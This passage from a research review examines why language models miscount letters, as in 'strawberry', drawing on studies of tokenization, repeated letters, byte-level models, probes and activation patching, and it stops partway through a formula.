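
Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, made that comparison. They gave eight models 10,000 words, chosen at random from a list of a third of a million, and asked for the count of every letter in each word. If any count was wrong, they marked the whole word as wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63 to 74%. (The prompt used "strawberry" as its worked example, with the correct count of three r's.)

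Fu and colleagues looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word, and compared cases where both occurrences are in the same token with cases where they are in different tokens. The models made errors at similar rates in both cases. If models generally counted the tokens containing a letter, the error rates would differ greatly, so this result is evidence against that explanation.

However, Fu and colleagues don't report this comparison for words of equal length. Words in which a letter appears in two tokens are probably longer on average, and longer words produced more errors. If separate tokens made counting easier, the extra length could have hidden the benefit.

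They also calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between errors and several properties of a word. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that errors always rise with the property, and 0 would mean no consistent relation.

| Property of the word | GPT-4o | Range over the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
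| Number of letters | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Repeated letters (letters minus different letters) | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| Number of tokens | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Letters repeated across tokens | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.62 |

In every model, miscounting correlated most strongly with the number of repeated letters in a word. "Strawberry" scores 2 on this measure because it has ten letters, eight of them different. The number of tokens correlated much more weakly with miscounting, and Fu and colleagues conclude that tokenization is not the main problem.

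The near-zero correlation with frequency is surprising if models learn spellings from text, since text should contain more evidence about common words. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes had similarly detected letters in rare tokens at least as well as in common ones.

The scoring method exaggerates the effect of word length, because a word is scored as right only if every letter count is right, and longer words usually have more different letters to count. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each count right, whatever the word's length and independently of the other counts, it would get a word with five different letters right 77% of the time and one with eight different letters right 66% of the time.

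The token counts for GPT-4o may also be wrong. Fu and colleagues report that it splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", but in their prompt the word follows a space, and GPT-4o encodes "strawberry" with a preceding space as a single token. If they counted the test words' tokens without the space but presented the words with one, some of the counts are wrong, and such errors usually weaken a correlation.

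The results for individual letters are more relevant to "strawberry". The models rarely reported letters that a word doesn't contain, and they made far more errors on letters that occur more than once. When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were too low, like the answer "two" for the r's in "strawberry". When a letter occurred once, most wrong answers were too high for all but one model.

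### What if a model always answered "one"?

Most of Xu and Ma's 500 questions were about a letter that occurs only once in its word. The count ranged from one to four but averaged 1.22, so at most 22% of the questions had an answer above one. A program that always answered "one" would therefore have scored at least 78%.

GPT-4o's score of 82.4% is hardly better than that, and all eight open models scored lower. Llama 3 got 65.4% of the questions wrong, so at least 43% of all its answers were errors about letters that occur once. In one example from Xu and Ma, it counts two a's in "confusable". Such mistakes are overcounts, while the "strawberry" mistake is an undercount, so a model's overall score in this test is a poor measure of how it handles repeated letters.

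In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,000 questions, with one, two and three as equally common answers. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "one" to almost every question, which would have scored well on Xu and Ma's questions.

Xu and Ma also tried other wordings of the question. GPT-4o's score rose to 93.4% when they asked how often the letter shows up, and Llama 3's ranged from 22.4% to 55.4% over six wordings. Because no wording helped consistently, they conclude that the failures don't depend on the phrasing. But Llama 3's accuracy more than doubled from the lowest-scoring wording to the highest, while the words, and presumably their splits, stayed the same. So the split of a word can't by itself determine whether the model counts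 correctly.

Besides asking the models to count a letter, Xu and Ma gave them three related tasks with the same words. GPT-4o was right 87.4% of the time when asked whether a word contains a given string, 92.0% when asked how many letters it has, and 89.2% when asked how many different letters it has. Xu and Ma used these tasks to test three proposed causes, including tokenization, which they tested with single-letter tokens.

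Another proposed cause was that models had seen too little text split into separate letters. Xu and Ma gave the models film reviews with the words split into letters and asked whether each review was positive or negative. Accuracy fell only slightly, which they took as evidence against the idea. But a model that can recognise words from their separate letters might still be bad at working out which letters a token contains, which it must do to count them. It could also judge a review correctly after recognising only a few words.

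The last proposed cause was the architecture. Gilad Yehudai and colleagues had argued mathematically that the size of a transformer's vectors limits how well it can count, and that counting should be harder when there are more distinct letters. Xu and Ma tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on words of 8 and 12 letters, varying the number of distinct letters, and found no clear effect.

Xu and Ma's test shows that the number of different letters in a word is a poor predictor of errors, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the proposed limit. Among words of equal length, those with more different letters have fewer repeated ones, and Fu and colleagues found that fewer repeats go with fewer errors. This benefit could have cancelled out any harm from the variety of letters.

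### Counting letters and locating them

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), the largest of these studies, used 175,000 strings of four to ten letters, with equal numbers of each length. Seven models, including GPT-4o and two large Llamas, had to count a given letter, count how many different letters a word contains, and find the position of a letter's first or last occurrence.

The table shows average accuracy and average correlations with a correct answer. Negative numbers mean that accuracy falls as the property increases.

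| Task | Accuracy | Word length | Right answer | Number of tokens | Letters per token | Length of the letter's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 77.3% | −0.209 | −0.307 | −0.048 | −0.136 | – |
| Count different letters | 48.0% | −0.383 | −0.233 | −0.143 | −0.219 | – |
| Find first occurrence | 43.6% | −0.185 | −0.306 | 0.000 | −0.160 | −0.230 |
| Find last occurrence | 32.4% | −0.185 | 0.071 | −0.039 | −0.134 | −0.148 |

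The best predictor of whether a model would miscount a letter was how many times the letter occurred in the word. Models made more errors when it occurred more often. The number of tokens in the word had almost no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.009 for GPT-4o.

Tokens mattered more for finding a letter's position. GPT-4o did worse when the letter was in a longer token. The correlations were −0.245 for the letter's first occurrence and −0.259 for its last, the strongest of any property for that model. Uzan and Pinter suggest that long tokens hide the positions of their letters. But averaged over all seven models, other properties had stronger correlations than token length.

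They also checked whether different models made mistakes on the same counting questions and found negligible overlap. The two Llama models use the same tokenizer, so they split each word the same way. The larger one got 18.8% of the counting questions wrong and the smaller one 38.1%. If the smaller model had repeated all of the larger one's errors, both would have missed 49% of the questions that either missed. If their errors were unrelated, that figure would be about 14%. The negligible overlap suggests that the same split does not reliably produce the same mistake.

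### More tokens or longer tokens

The number of tokens is a poor measure of how much tokenization hides, because

word length = number of tokens × average letters per token.

Among words of the same length, those split into more tokens have fewer letters per token. A ten-letter word can be a single token, with one number representing all ten letters, or five tokens of two letters each. More tokens should therefore improve counting if the problem is that letters are hidden inside tokens, but worsen it if the problem is adding up counts across tokens. The two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero between token count and accuracy.

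To remove the effect of word length, one can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates the relation between accuracy and tokens among words of the same length. Writing *c* for correctness, *t* for the number of tokens and *l* for word length,

*r*(*c*,*t* given *l*) = [*r*(*c*,*t*) − *r*(*c*,*l*) *r*(*t*,*l*)] / √{[1 − *r*(*c*,*l*)²][1 − *r*(*t*,*l*)²]}.

Uzan and Pinter don't report the correlation between a word's number of tokens and its length. If it was 0.5, their average figures for counting a letter would give a partial correlation of about +0.07. For GPT-4o, the partial correlation is positive whenever longer words have more tokens. So among words of equal length, letters may have been slightly easier to count in those with more tokens, as one would expect if long tokens hide letters.

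*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a partial correlation in the opposite direction. Across 2,007 words, with length held constant, success was slightly lower for words with more tokens (−0.110). Success had a much stronger negative correlation with word length (−0.446), and the effect of token count was clear only for words of five and six letters. But the models in that study had to find words that met spelling constraints, so the result may not apply to counting.

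In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect of tokens. They asked eight open models how many letters a word has in total. Without a "thinking" mode, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. They attribute the drop to tokenization, but words of six or more tokens are also much longer than words of one.

Larni and colleagues' comparison of English words with random strings is better because each string has the same number of letters as its word. Tokenizers have few long tokens for random strings, so these had about 1.9 letters per token, compared with about 3.2 for the English words. If familiarity helped, the English words should have been easier. Across all their tasks and settings, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them.

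This result supports the idea that long tokens make letters harder to use, although most comparisons showed no significant difference. Random strings also differ from English words in ways other than tokenization. For example, a model may guess the length of a word it recognises but process a meaningless string in more detail.

These studies conflict largely because they measured different things. Fu and colleagues required every letter count in a word to be right, Xu and Ma asked mostly about letters that occur once, and Larni and colleagues asked for the length of the whole word. How a word is split into tokens could affect each task differently. In counting one letter, the task closest to "strawberry", how often the letter repeats predicts errors better than the number of tokens does.

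### Why a weak correlation doesn't clear tokenization

All of these studies compare one tokenized word with another. They can test whether some splits are worse than others, but not whether models would count better without tokens.

Tokenization could cause most miscounts even if the number of tokens in a word didn't predict them. Suppose a model would count correctly 95% of the time if it received separate letters, but only 75% of the time if it received tokens, however many the word has. The number of tokens would then have zero correlation with errors, yet tokenization would cause 20 of the 25 percentage points of error.

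A single-token word can't stand in for an untokenized word, because the model still receives one number in place of all its letters. "Strawberry" is a single token for GPT-4o in the plainest form of the question.

Different models also split the same word differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" has four tokens in one model and nine in early Llama models. But, as with the decimal error, models with different tokenizers also differ in other ways.

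The finding that repeated letters predict errors is also compatible with tokenization as a general cause. A model can answer "one" by detecting that a letter is present and defaulting to a count of one, which is usually right. To answer "three", it needs information about how often the letter occurs in each token, which tokenization may obscure more than the letter's presence. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes tested only for presence, so their results don't show whether GPT-J's vectors distinguish the two r's in "berry" from the one in "raw".

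Repeated letters might be just as hard to count for a model that received each letter separately, because it would still have to keep a running total. To find out, researchers have to change the tokens.

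## What happens to letter counting when the tokens are changed?

A user can change the tokens by typing a word differently, as legoktm did by putting spaces between the letters of "strawberry". Researchers have made the same kind of change to thousands of strings. They have also trained models on text split at random, or on text with no multi-letter tokens. Their results show that tokenization makes letters harder to use, but that models still miscount when every letter is a separate token.

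### One token for each letter

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on random strings of a's and b's. They wrote each string in four ways. In a solid string such as "abaab", the tokenizer usually joins two to four letters into one token. Spaces or commas between the letters put each letter in a different token, though that token often includes the separator. Quotation marks around each letter, with commas between them, leave each letter alone in its token.

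Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 strings in each of three length ranges. In one condition, the model answered directly. In the other, they prompted it to go through the string and write down the running count at each step. The table gives the percentage of answers with the correct number of a's.

| Form of the string | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20, step by step | 20–30, direct | 20–30, step by step | 30–40, direct | 30–40, step by step |
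|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

For the shortest strings, switching from the solid form to quoted letters removed 94% of the errors when the model counted step by step, but only about 30% when it answered directly. The second figure is more relevant to "strawberry", because the chatbots usually gave the wrong answer straight away.

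When GPT-4o mini answered directly, it was wrong about half the time on the shortest strings and 92% of the time on the longest. Each letter was in a separate token, so tokenization can't explain these errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that counting one item after another takes more steps as the string gets longer, while a transformer that answers directly can take only as many steps as it has layers. Writing down the running count lets it take more steps.

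This limit is unlikely to explain the error with "strawberry", which has only three r's. Zhang and colleagues say that a model of GPT-4's size should have enough layers to count to ten internally. Their shortest strings averaged about 15 letters, perhaps half of them a's, so the correct count was typically around seven. A model that often fails to count seven separate a's might still count three separate r's correctly.

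Step-by-step counting made the results worse for solid strings of more than 20 letters. The model has to work out the letters in each token before it can write down a count for each letter, and one mistake can make the total wrong. When it answers directly, it may estimate the total instead, and sometimes get it right.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues tested only with step-by-step counting, did much better on solid strings. It counted the a's correctly in 86.3% of the shortest and 50.6% of the longest. With commas, it scored 94.9% and 91.4%. Its scores were slightly lower with quoted letters, at 93.0% and 87.3%, perhaps because the extra tokens made the written reasoning too long.

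### Did the tokens make the difference, or the separators?

Zhang and colleagues don't fully address one complication in the GPT-4o mini results. Putting spaces between the letters already places each letter in a separate token. Yet in the shortest strings, changing from solid text to spaces raised step-by-step accuracy by only 13 points, while changing from spaces to quoted letters raised it by another 38.

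Zhang and colleagues think the second gain arises because the model recognises a token that combines a letter with a space less easily than a bare letter. The results for b show almost the same pattern as those for a, with 63.7% for spaces and 96.5% for quoted letters, which suggests that the gain for a is not explained by "a" also being the English article.

Another possible reason is that a row of quoted letters looks like a list in code, and models are trained on many programs that count the items in a list. The punctuation may also help the model keep its place. Either effect would improve counting without giving the model any information about the letters. If we attribute to tokenization only the difference in errors between unbroken and space-separated strings, it accounts for about 23% of the errors in the shortest strings, with or without step-by-step counting.

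To separate the two effects, researchers could put chunks of several letters, such as "ab" and "baa", in quotation marks with commas between them, so that the string looks like a list but the letters in each chunk still share tokens. If accuracy rose as much as it did with single letters, the improvement would come from the list format.

The longer input is a less serious problem. Separators multiply the number of tokens, which should make counting harder, but the separated strings still gave better results. With Claude, the extra length may have hidden part of the benefit of the separators.

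Random strings probably exaggerate the harm from tokenization. A token such as "abaa" is rare in ordinary text, so a model has had few chances to learn its spelling. But Llama 3 8B could spell 94% of its longer tokens. The results for solid strings therefore don't show how often GPT-4o mini miscounts letters in ordinary words.

In the longest strings, all the errors were undercounts when the letters ran together, as they do in "strawberry". Most errors were also undercounts when each letter was in quotation marks, usually by one to three. So an undercount alone isn't evidence that tokenization caused the error.

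Researchers can avoid separators by giving an open model the same text in different tokens. The tokenizer would normally turn "berry" into one token, but its list of tokens also contains "b", "e", "r" and "y", so a researcher can feed the model those instead. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) explains that both versions spell the same string, so any difference in the answer must come from how the text was split.

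*Broken Tokens?* (2025) applies the method to letter counting in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Transluce and Sandoval used to study the decimal error. The test had 1,001 questions, each about the most common letter in a token of five to ten characters. The model did better when it received the characters separately, although it was trained on text split into ordinary tokens.

Xu and Ma had found no improvement when they gave models single-letter tokens. The results may differ because most of Xu and Ma's questions were about letters that occur once in a word, while the most common letter in a word often occurs two or three times. If tokens mainly make repeated letters hard to detect, separating the letters would help models count repeated letters but would hardly help with letters that occur once. Testing this would require running both sets of questions on the same model.

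The improvement is also stronger evidence than Xu and Ma's finding of no improvement, because the unfamiliar split should have made counting harder for the model.

### Why were rare letters easier to count?

Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini counted b's more accurately than a's, and z's more accurately than e's, as long as the letters were separate and the model counted step by step. To check whether this depended on how common a letter is in English, they made strings of 80 to 100 letters from z, b, r and e.

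| Letter | Share of English text | Correct with commas | Correct with quotation marks and commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.07% | 36.0% | 61.6% |
| b | 1.48% | 36.6% | 60.2% |
| r | 6.02% | 28.3% | 54.1% |
| e | 12.70% | 24.3% | 51.9% |

Their explanation is that the vector of a common letter carries more information besides the letter's identity. The "a" token, for instance, is also an article. This extra information could interfere with the attention heads that match letters. A rare letter has fewer other uses, so its vector would stand out more.

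Zhang and colleagues didn't look inside a model to test this, and accuracy doesn't change evenly with letter frequency. The model counted b and z almost equally well, though b is about 20 times as common. Accuracy drops between b and r, which differ only fourfold in frequency. With only four letters, some other property could easily produce the same order.

Letters sharing a token can't explain the difference, because no letters shared one in this test. Models therefore have some trouble with particular letters even when the letters are in separate tokens. The letter in the "strawberry" question, r, is one of the two harder letters tested.

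### Training on changing splits

Changing the input of a finished model doesn't show what it would have learned from differently split text. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested this in *StochasTok* by splitting tokens at random during training. The method starts with the ordinary tokens and repeatedly picks one at random. If two shorter tokens in the tokenizer's list together spell the same text, the method replaces the token with that pair. "Example" might become "exam" and "ple" in one place and stay whole in another. By default, the method makes one attempt for every ten tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens grows to at most 1,100.

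They trained a model with 50 million parameters on web text split in this way, and a second on the same text in ordinary tokens. They trained a third on text split with BPE-dropout, an older method that randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, and gave a fourth no training on general text.

Sims and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on word games, using ordinary tokens. In one game, the model has to say which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's. In others, it has to find the longest word, or the one that contains "ec". The model trained with StochasTok soon reached nearly perfect accuracy. The one trained with BPE-dropout did clearly worse, and the one trained on ordinary tokens did worse still, never reaching high accuracy.

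Every model received the games in the same ordinary tokens, so the difference must come from the earlier training. A model can evidently answer questions about letters from whole tokens if it has learned in training how those tokens break up. This fits Kaushal and Mahowald's finding that models learn spellings partly from words being split into tokens inconsistently, and the effect here is much larger than the few points they measured.

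In a second experiment, Sims and colleagues trained two copies of the 50-million-parameter model, which had already trained for 30,000 steps on ordinary tokens, for another 2,000 steps, one with random splits and one without. Only the copy with random splits could then learn the games almost perfectly. The copies had the same starting point and the same amount of extra training, so the splits are the only plausible cause of the difference. Training GPT-2 for another 7,000 steps with random splits also helped considerably, while the same number of steps with ordinary tokens had no effect.

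In the StochasTok model, the vectors for different splits of the same word became more alike from layer to layer, which didn't happen in the ordinary model. The StochasTok model had apparently learned to treat "example" and "exam" plus "ple" as the same word, which would require it to represent how the tokens relate to each other.

Sims and colleagues describe their tasks as including character counting, but the closest one is a game of picking the word with the most of a given letter. Detecting an n isn't enough to choose "continent" over "reason", because both words contain the letter, but the model doesn't have to work out that "continent" has exactly three. The models were also very small. The largest one trained from scratch had 275 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Llama 3 8B.

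The method also worked for adding long numbers. A model that learned addition with one token per character was almost perfect on questions in that format but got nearly everything wrong when the digits were tokenized differently. A model trained with StochasTok was almost perfect in all four formats that Sims and colleagues tried. They didn't test decimals, but the same approach could show whether having 11 as a single token contributes to the error with 9.11.

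### Why knowledge of letters comes late

In *The Strawberry Problem* (2025), Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues studied how long a model takes to learn which letters its tokens contain. Ordinary text rarely spells words out, because any reader can see the letters.

To avoid the irregularities of English, researchers invented vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 "words", each a random string of four, six or eight letters and each a single token. They then trained small transformers with 10 million parameters on 19 tasks, using sentences of 16 words. Seven tasks involved moving or removing whole words. The other 12 involved letters, such as writing a sentence backwards or deleting every r, which would turn "Strawberries are red" into "Stawbeies ae ed".

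The models learned the word tasks easily. Their accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer.

Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring, because an answer counted only if every character was right. A sentence of 16 four-letter words has 64 letters. A model that got each letter right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 4% of such sentences fully right, while one that did so 99% of the time would get about 53%. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but say the turning points also appear in the probabilities the model gives to the right answer. The scoring also can't explain why larger vocabularies delay the rise when the words have the same length.

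They explain the delay with percolation, a theory of how separate points join into a connected network. Here each token and each letter is a point, and a line joins a token to a letter once the model has learned that the token contains it. At first the lines form many small clusters. When the number of lines passes a threshold, most of the points suddenly join into one large cluster. In this account, that is when the model stops memorising separate facts and begins to generalise.

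The theory predicts that, for tokens of the same length, the delay grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should make the delay about 1.41 times as long. The table shows the training step at which accuracy on the letter tasks began to rise, for two vocabularies of four-letter words.

| Model size | 8,192 words | 16,384 words | 8,192 words, with character module | 16,384 words, with character module |
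|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | over 750,000 | over 750,000 | 77,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |

Doubling the vocabulary made the delay 1.44 and 1.36 times as long in the two larger models without the module, close to the prediction. That supports the square-root rule, but other learning processes could follow it too. Cosma and colleagues didn't count the connections a model had learned, so they didn't observe the network forming.

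The character module in the table is their proposed remedy. It is a small, one-layer transformer that reads the letters of each token, and the main model can use its output through attention. The main model still reads and writes ordinary tokens. With the module, even the smallest model learned the letter tasks, about as early as a model 15 times its size did without it.

The module's benefit is more likely to come from access to the letters than from extra capacity, although it adds about a million parameters to the smallest model. Making the module much smaller hardly changed the results, and enlarging the main model helped far less than adding the module. On Wikipedia sentences, with the real tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the small model without the module never learned which letters its tokens contain, while the version with the module improved considerably.

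Cosma and colleagues deliberately left counting out of their tasks. To delete every r from "strawberries", a model must find all three, but it writes its answer piece by piece and never has to give a total. A model might delete them all correctly and still answer "two" when asked how many there are.

### Models that read bytes

The most radical change is to remove multi-letter tokens. A byte-level model reads text as bytes, the units computers use to store it, and each English letter is one byte. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained byte-level models and ordinary ones from scratch on the same number of words.

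Edman and Fraser tested the models on *CUTE* (2024), a set of tasks such as inserting a letter into a word. CUTE has no counting task. It pairs letter tasks with similar tasks on whole words, which helps to show whether a model has trouble with the letters or with the instructions. Before the test, Edman and Fraser gave each model 500 practice examples per task, either alone or mixed with ordinary text so that the examples made up only 1% of the total.

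The table gives CUTE scores for 12-layer models. In three of them, the ten middle layers did some or all of their computation on one position per word instead of one per byte.

| Model | Practice examples alone | Practice examples mixed into text |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 94.0 | 31.2 |
| Middle layers work on words | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Middle layers: attention on bytes, MLP on words | 64.0 | 23.9 |
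| Middle layers: attention on words, MLP on bytes | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary tokens | 35.5 | 23.1 |

Giving a model every letter as input is evidently not enough for it to do well on letter tasks. The model whose middle layers worked on words received every byte but did worse than the model with ordinary tokens. Giving its attention heads access to individual bytes recovered most of the lost performance, while doing the same for its MLPs hardly helped. This suggests that letter tasks depend on attention heads that can pick out single letters.

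With 24 layers and four times as much text, almost all the models that took bytes as input scored above 90 after training on the tasks alone, even those that worked partly on words. The model with ordinary tokens scored 46.4.

Bytes make a text several times longer, so the 24-layer byte-level model took about 3.2 times as long to train as the 24-layer model with ordinary tokens. Extra computation doesn't explain its lead, though. A 12-layer byte-level model needed less computation than the 24-layer model with ordinary tokens, but scored 94.0 against 46.4 when the practice examples were presented alone. When the examples were mixed into text, the two scored about the same, 31.2 and 33.1.

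The advantage is also less clear among larger models. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares three earlier byte-level models of about seven billion parameters with Olmo 3 7B, which uses ordinary tokens. The byte-level models scored between 50.8 and 54.2 on CUTE, and Olmo 3 scored 56.9. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 made up for its tokens by training on more text. Each byte-level model also groups bytes or was trained differently from Olmo 3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokens.

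Minixhofer and colleagues then converted Olmo 3 into a byte-level model, Bolmo, which scored 78.6, a gain of 21.7 points. But Bolmo's extra training included exercises in the style of CUTE, about 21 million tokens of them by Edman and Fraser's count. Edman and Fraser report a score of 72.9 for its equivalent with ordinary tokens, apparently Olmo 3 after the same extra training. On those figures, the training accounts for 16 points of the gain and the change to bytes for 5.7.

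Most language models still use ordinary tokens because they require less computation. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that byte-level models predict text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

No one seems to have published a comparison of byte-level and token-based models on letter counting. Researchers could start with Edman and Fraser's two 24-layer models. They could fine-tune both to answer with a single number, using equal numbers of words in which the letter occurs once, twice and three times, and then test them on new words. If the byte-level model also did much worse on letters that occur three times, repeated letters would be hard to count even without tokens that hide them.

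## Does a model that miscounts letters hold the right count inside?

A reader described using Monitor to study letter counting in a comment under Transluce's founding letter. When the reader asked "How many rs are in berry?", Llama answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, which the reader linked to "Rs", an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer, two.

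The reader tried one prompt and reports no controls, such as suppressing other neurons that were equally active. The question contains the string "rs", so the rupee neurons may have been responding to the wording. If those neurons caused the error, Llama should answer correctly without any suppression when asked how often the letter r occurs in "berry", which lacks that string. The new answer could also be a guess. A model that tends to answer "two" would be right about "berry" and wrong about "bread" and "strawberry".

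If the rupee neurons were only a distraction, Llama had what it needed to count correctly even when it answered zero. Datta and colleagues similarly argue that, in letter counting in general, models often work out the right count and the last layers then suppress it. They have better evidence that the count is inside the model than that anything suppresses it.

### Reading letter counts from a model's vectors

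Datta and colleagues studied twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tested two sizes each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with each size in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The base models had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the highest-scoring token counted as the answer.

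The right answer was one, two or three equally often, and the base models scored close to 33%. Gemma and Qwen answered "one" almost every time, while Llama 3.2 3B gave each of the three answers about equally often. Most instruction-tuned models alternated between "one" and "two" and were right about 40% of the time.

These habits make the other accuracy figures hard to interpret. The models did worse on vowels than on consonants, and worse on words with more tokens. But a model that always answers "one" will do worse on any group of questions where "one" is less often right, so these differences may not reflect what makes letters hard to count.

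To find out whether the vectors contain more than the answers reveal, Datta and colleagues trained linear probes. For a vector **h**, the probe computes one score for each possible count,

**z** = *W***h**,

and picks the count with the highest score. They trained a separate probe for each letter, on up to 1,000 words for each count and another 1,000 words without the letter. No word appeared in both the training and the test set.

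Probes on single tokens in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B predicted how many times a letter occurs in the token with over 90% accuracy. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes had tested only whether a letter is present, so this result is new evidence that a model can distinguish the two r's in "berry" from the one in "raw". Probes on the last token of a word predicted the count for the whole word with over 80% accuracy in most layers of all the models. At the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost by that point, but much of it remains.

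Datta and colleagues report that the probes also work when the model's answer is wrong. Simple arithmetic makes this likely. A model that scores 33% gets 67% of the questions wrong, while a probe that scores 80% gets only 20% wrong. Even if all the probe's errors fell on questions that the model also missed, the probe would be right on 70% of the model's errors. (This assumes that the probe is equally accurate on the questions the model answered.)

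### What a probe for r's can show

The probes' scores may overstate how well the model encodes letter counts. "Distribution" and "distributions" count as different words, so a probe could be trained on one and tested on the other. When Itzhak and Levy removed related tokens from the training data of their spelling probe, its score fell by about half. Longer words also tend to repeat more letters, so a probe can beat chance by estimating a word's length, as Sato and Sasano pointed out for earlier probes.

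Researchers often check a probe with a control task, in which they give each word a random label and see how well the probe learns the labels. Datta and colleagues argue that they didn't need one, because a probe can't memorise the counts of words it has never seen. That argument addresses memorisation, but the probe could still be relying on word length or on similarities to related words it was trained on.

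A more important limitation is that each probe counts only one letter. The probe for r learns from thousands of examples to count r's, but the model has to work out from the question which letter to count. If a model's vector for "strawberry" contains the word's spelling in some form, researchers could train 26 probes to read off 26 letter counts, even if the model had never counted anything.

To find out whether the model stores a word's spelling or counts the letters when asked, researchers could run the probe for r on prompts that ask how many b's are in "strawberry". If the probe predicts the number of r's as accurately as before, the information is part of how the model represents the word. If it is much more accurate when the question is about r's, the model is probably working out the count that the question asks for.

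### Do the last layers suppress the right answer?

For the claim of suppression, Datta and colleagues rely mainly on the logit lens. They used it to track the gap

*P*(the model's answer) − *P*(the right answer)

through the layers, averaged over about 100 questions that the model got wrong. The gap grew towards the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4 percentage points of suppression to the MLP in the second-to-last layer, 9 points to the attention heads in the last layer and 8 points to the last MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP accounts for almost all of it, about 7.5 points.

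But the gap can grow even as the right answer becomes more probable. Suppose a middle layer gives the wrong answer a probability of 2% and the right one 1%, with the rest spread over words and punctuation. If the last layers raise these to 60% and 20%, the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 40, although the right answer is now 20 times as probable as before.

The choice of questions also guarantees a positive gap at the end. The model's answer is the token with the highest final probability, so a wrong answer must be more probable than the right one. The gap starts near zero in early layers, where the lens rarely favours any number, so it must grow in later layers.

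Qwen2.5-3B answers "one" to nearly everything, so its last layers probably push towards "one" whatever the word is. This push looks like suppression of the right answer when the letter occurs two or three times, but it would help the right answer when the letter occurs once. The analysis leaves out these last questions, so it lacks a useful comparison with questions that the model answers correctly.

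The paper also gives two different explanations for the failure. One is that late layers override a correct answer. The other is that the model never converts the count the probes find into probabilities for "1", "2" and "3", so there is no correct answer to override. Researchers could decide between them by recording, at each layer, how often the right number is the most probable of the three. This share should rise well above 33% in the middle layers and then fall if late layers override a correct answer, but stay near 33% throughout if the model never converts the count.

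### What the patching experiment adds

Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, copying from a "clean" prompt, such as one asking for the a's in "apple", into a "corrupted" one, such as the same question about "ada". With Δ as the score of the clean prompt's right answer minus the average score of the two alternatives, they calculated

restoration = (Δ after patching − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted).

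If Δ is 2.0 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 0.8 after patching a component, the patch restores 20% of the difference.

Information from the word and the letter reached later positions in the middle and late layers, but no attention head specialised in carrying it. Heads in many layers had small effects, and even those with the largest effects had no recognisable attention pattern.

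This experiment provides limited evidence about errors because Datta and colleagues used only pairs in which Δ was positive in the clean run, meaning that the right number already scored higher than the average of the alternatives. The results therefore show which components help the model when it already favours the right answer, but an explanation of the error has to cover prompts where it doesn't.

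They cite one head in Qwen2.5-3B as evidence of suppression, because copying in its clean value made the result 10 to 15% worse. They say this head is in the last layer, which they number 32, but the model has 36 layers. The head may still work against the right answer, but it doesn't confirm that the last layer does.

The most direct test would be to switch off the supposed suppressors and see whether the model counts better. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on locating the failure and haven't tried to repair it. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the late components override a correct count or supply a default answer because no usable count has reached them.

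### A count that the output can't read

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes that the model stores the count in a direction that its final scoring matrix hardly reads. This matrix has one row for each token, and the score of a digit *k* is the product of its row **w***ₖ* with the final vector. Suppose that the vector consists of a fixed part **h**₀ plus *n* times a direction **c**, where *n* is the count. The score is then

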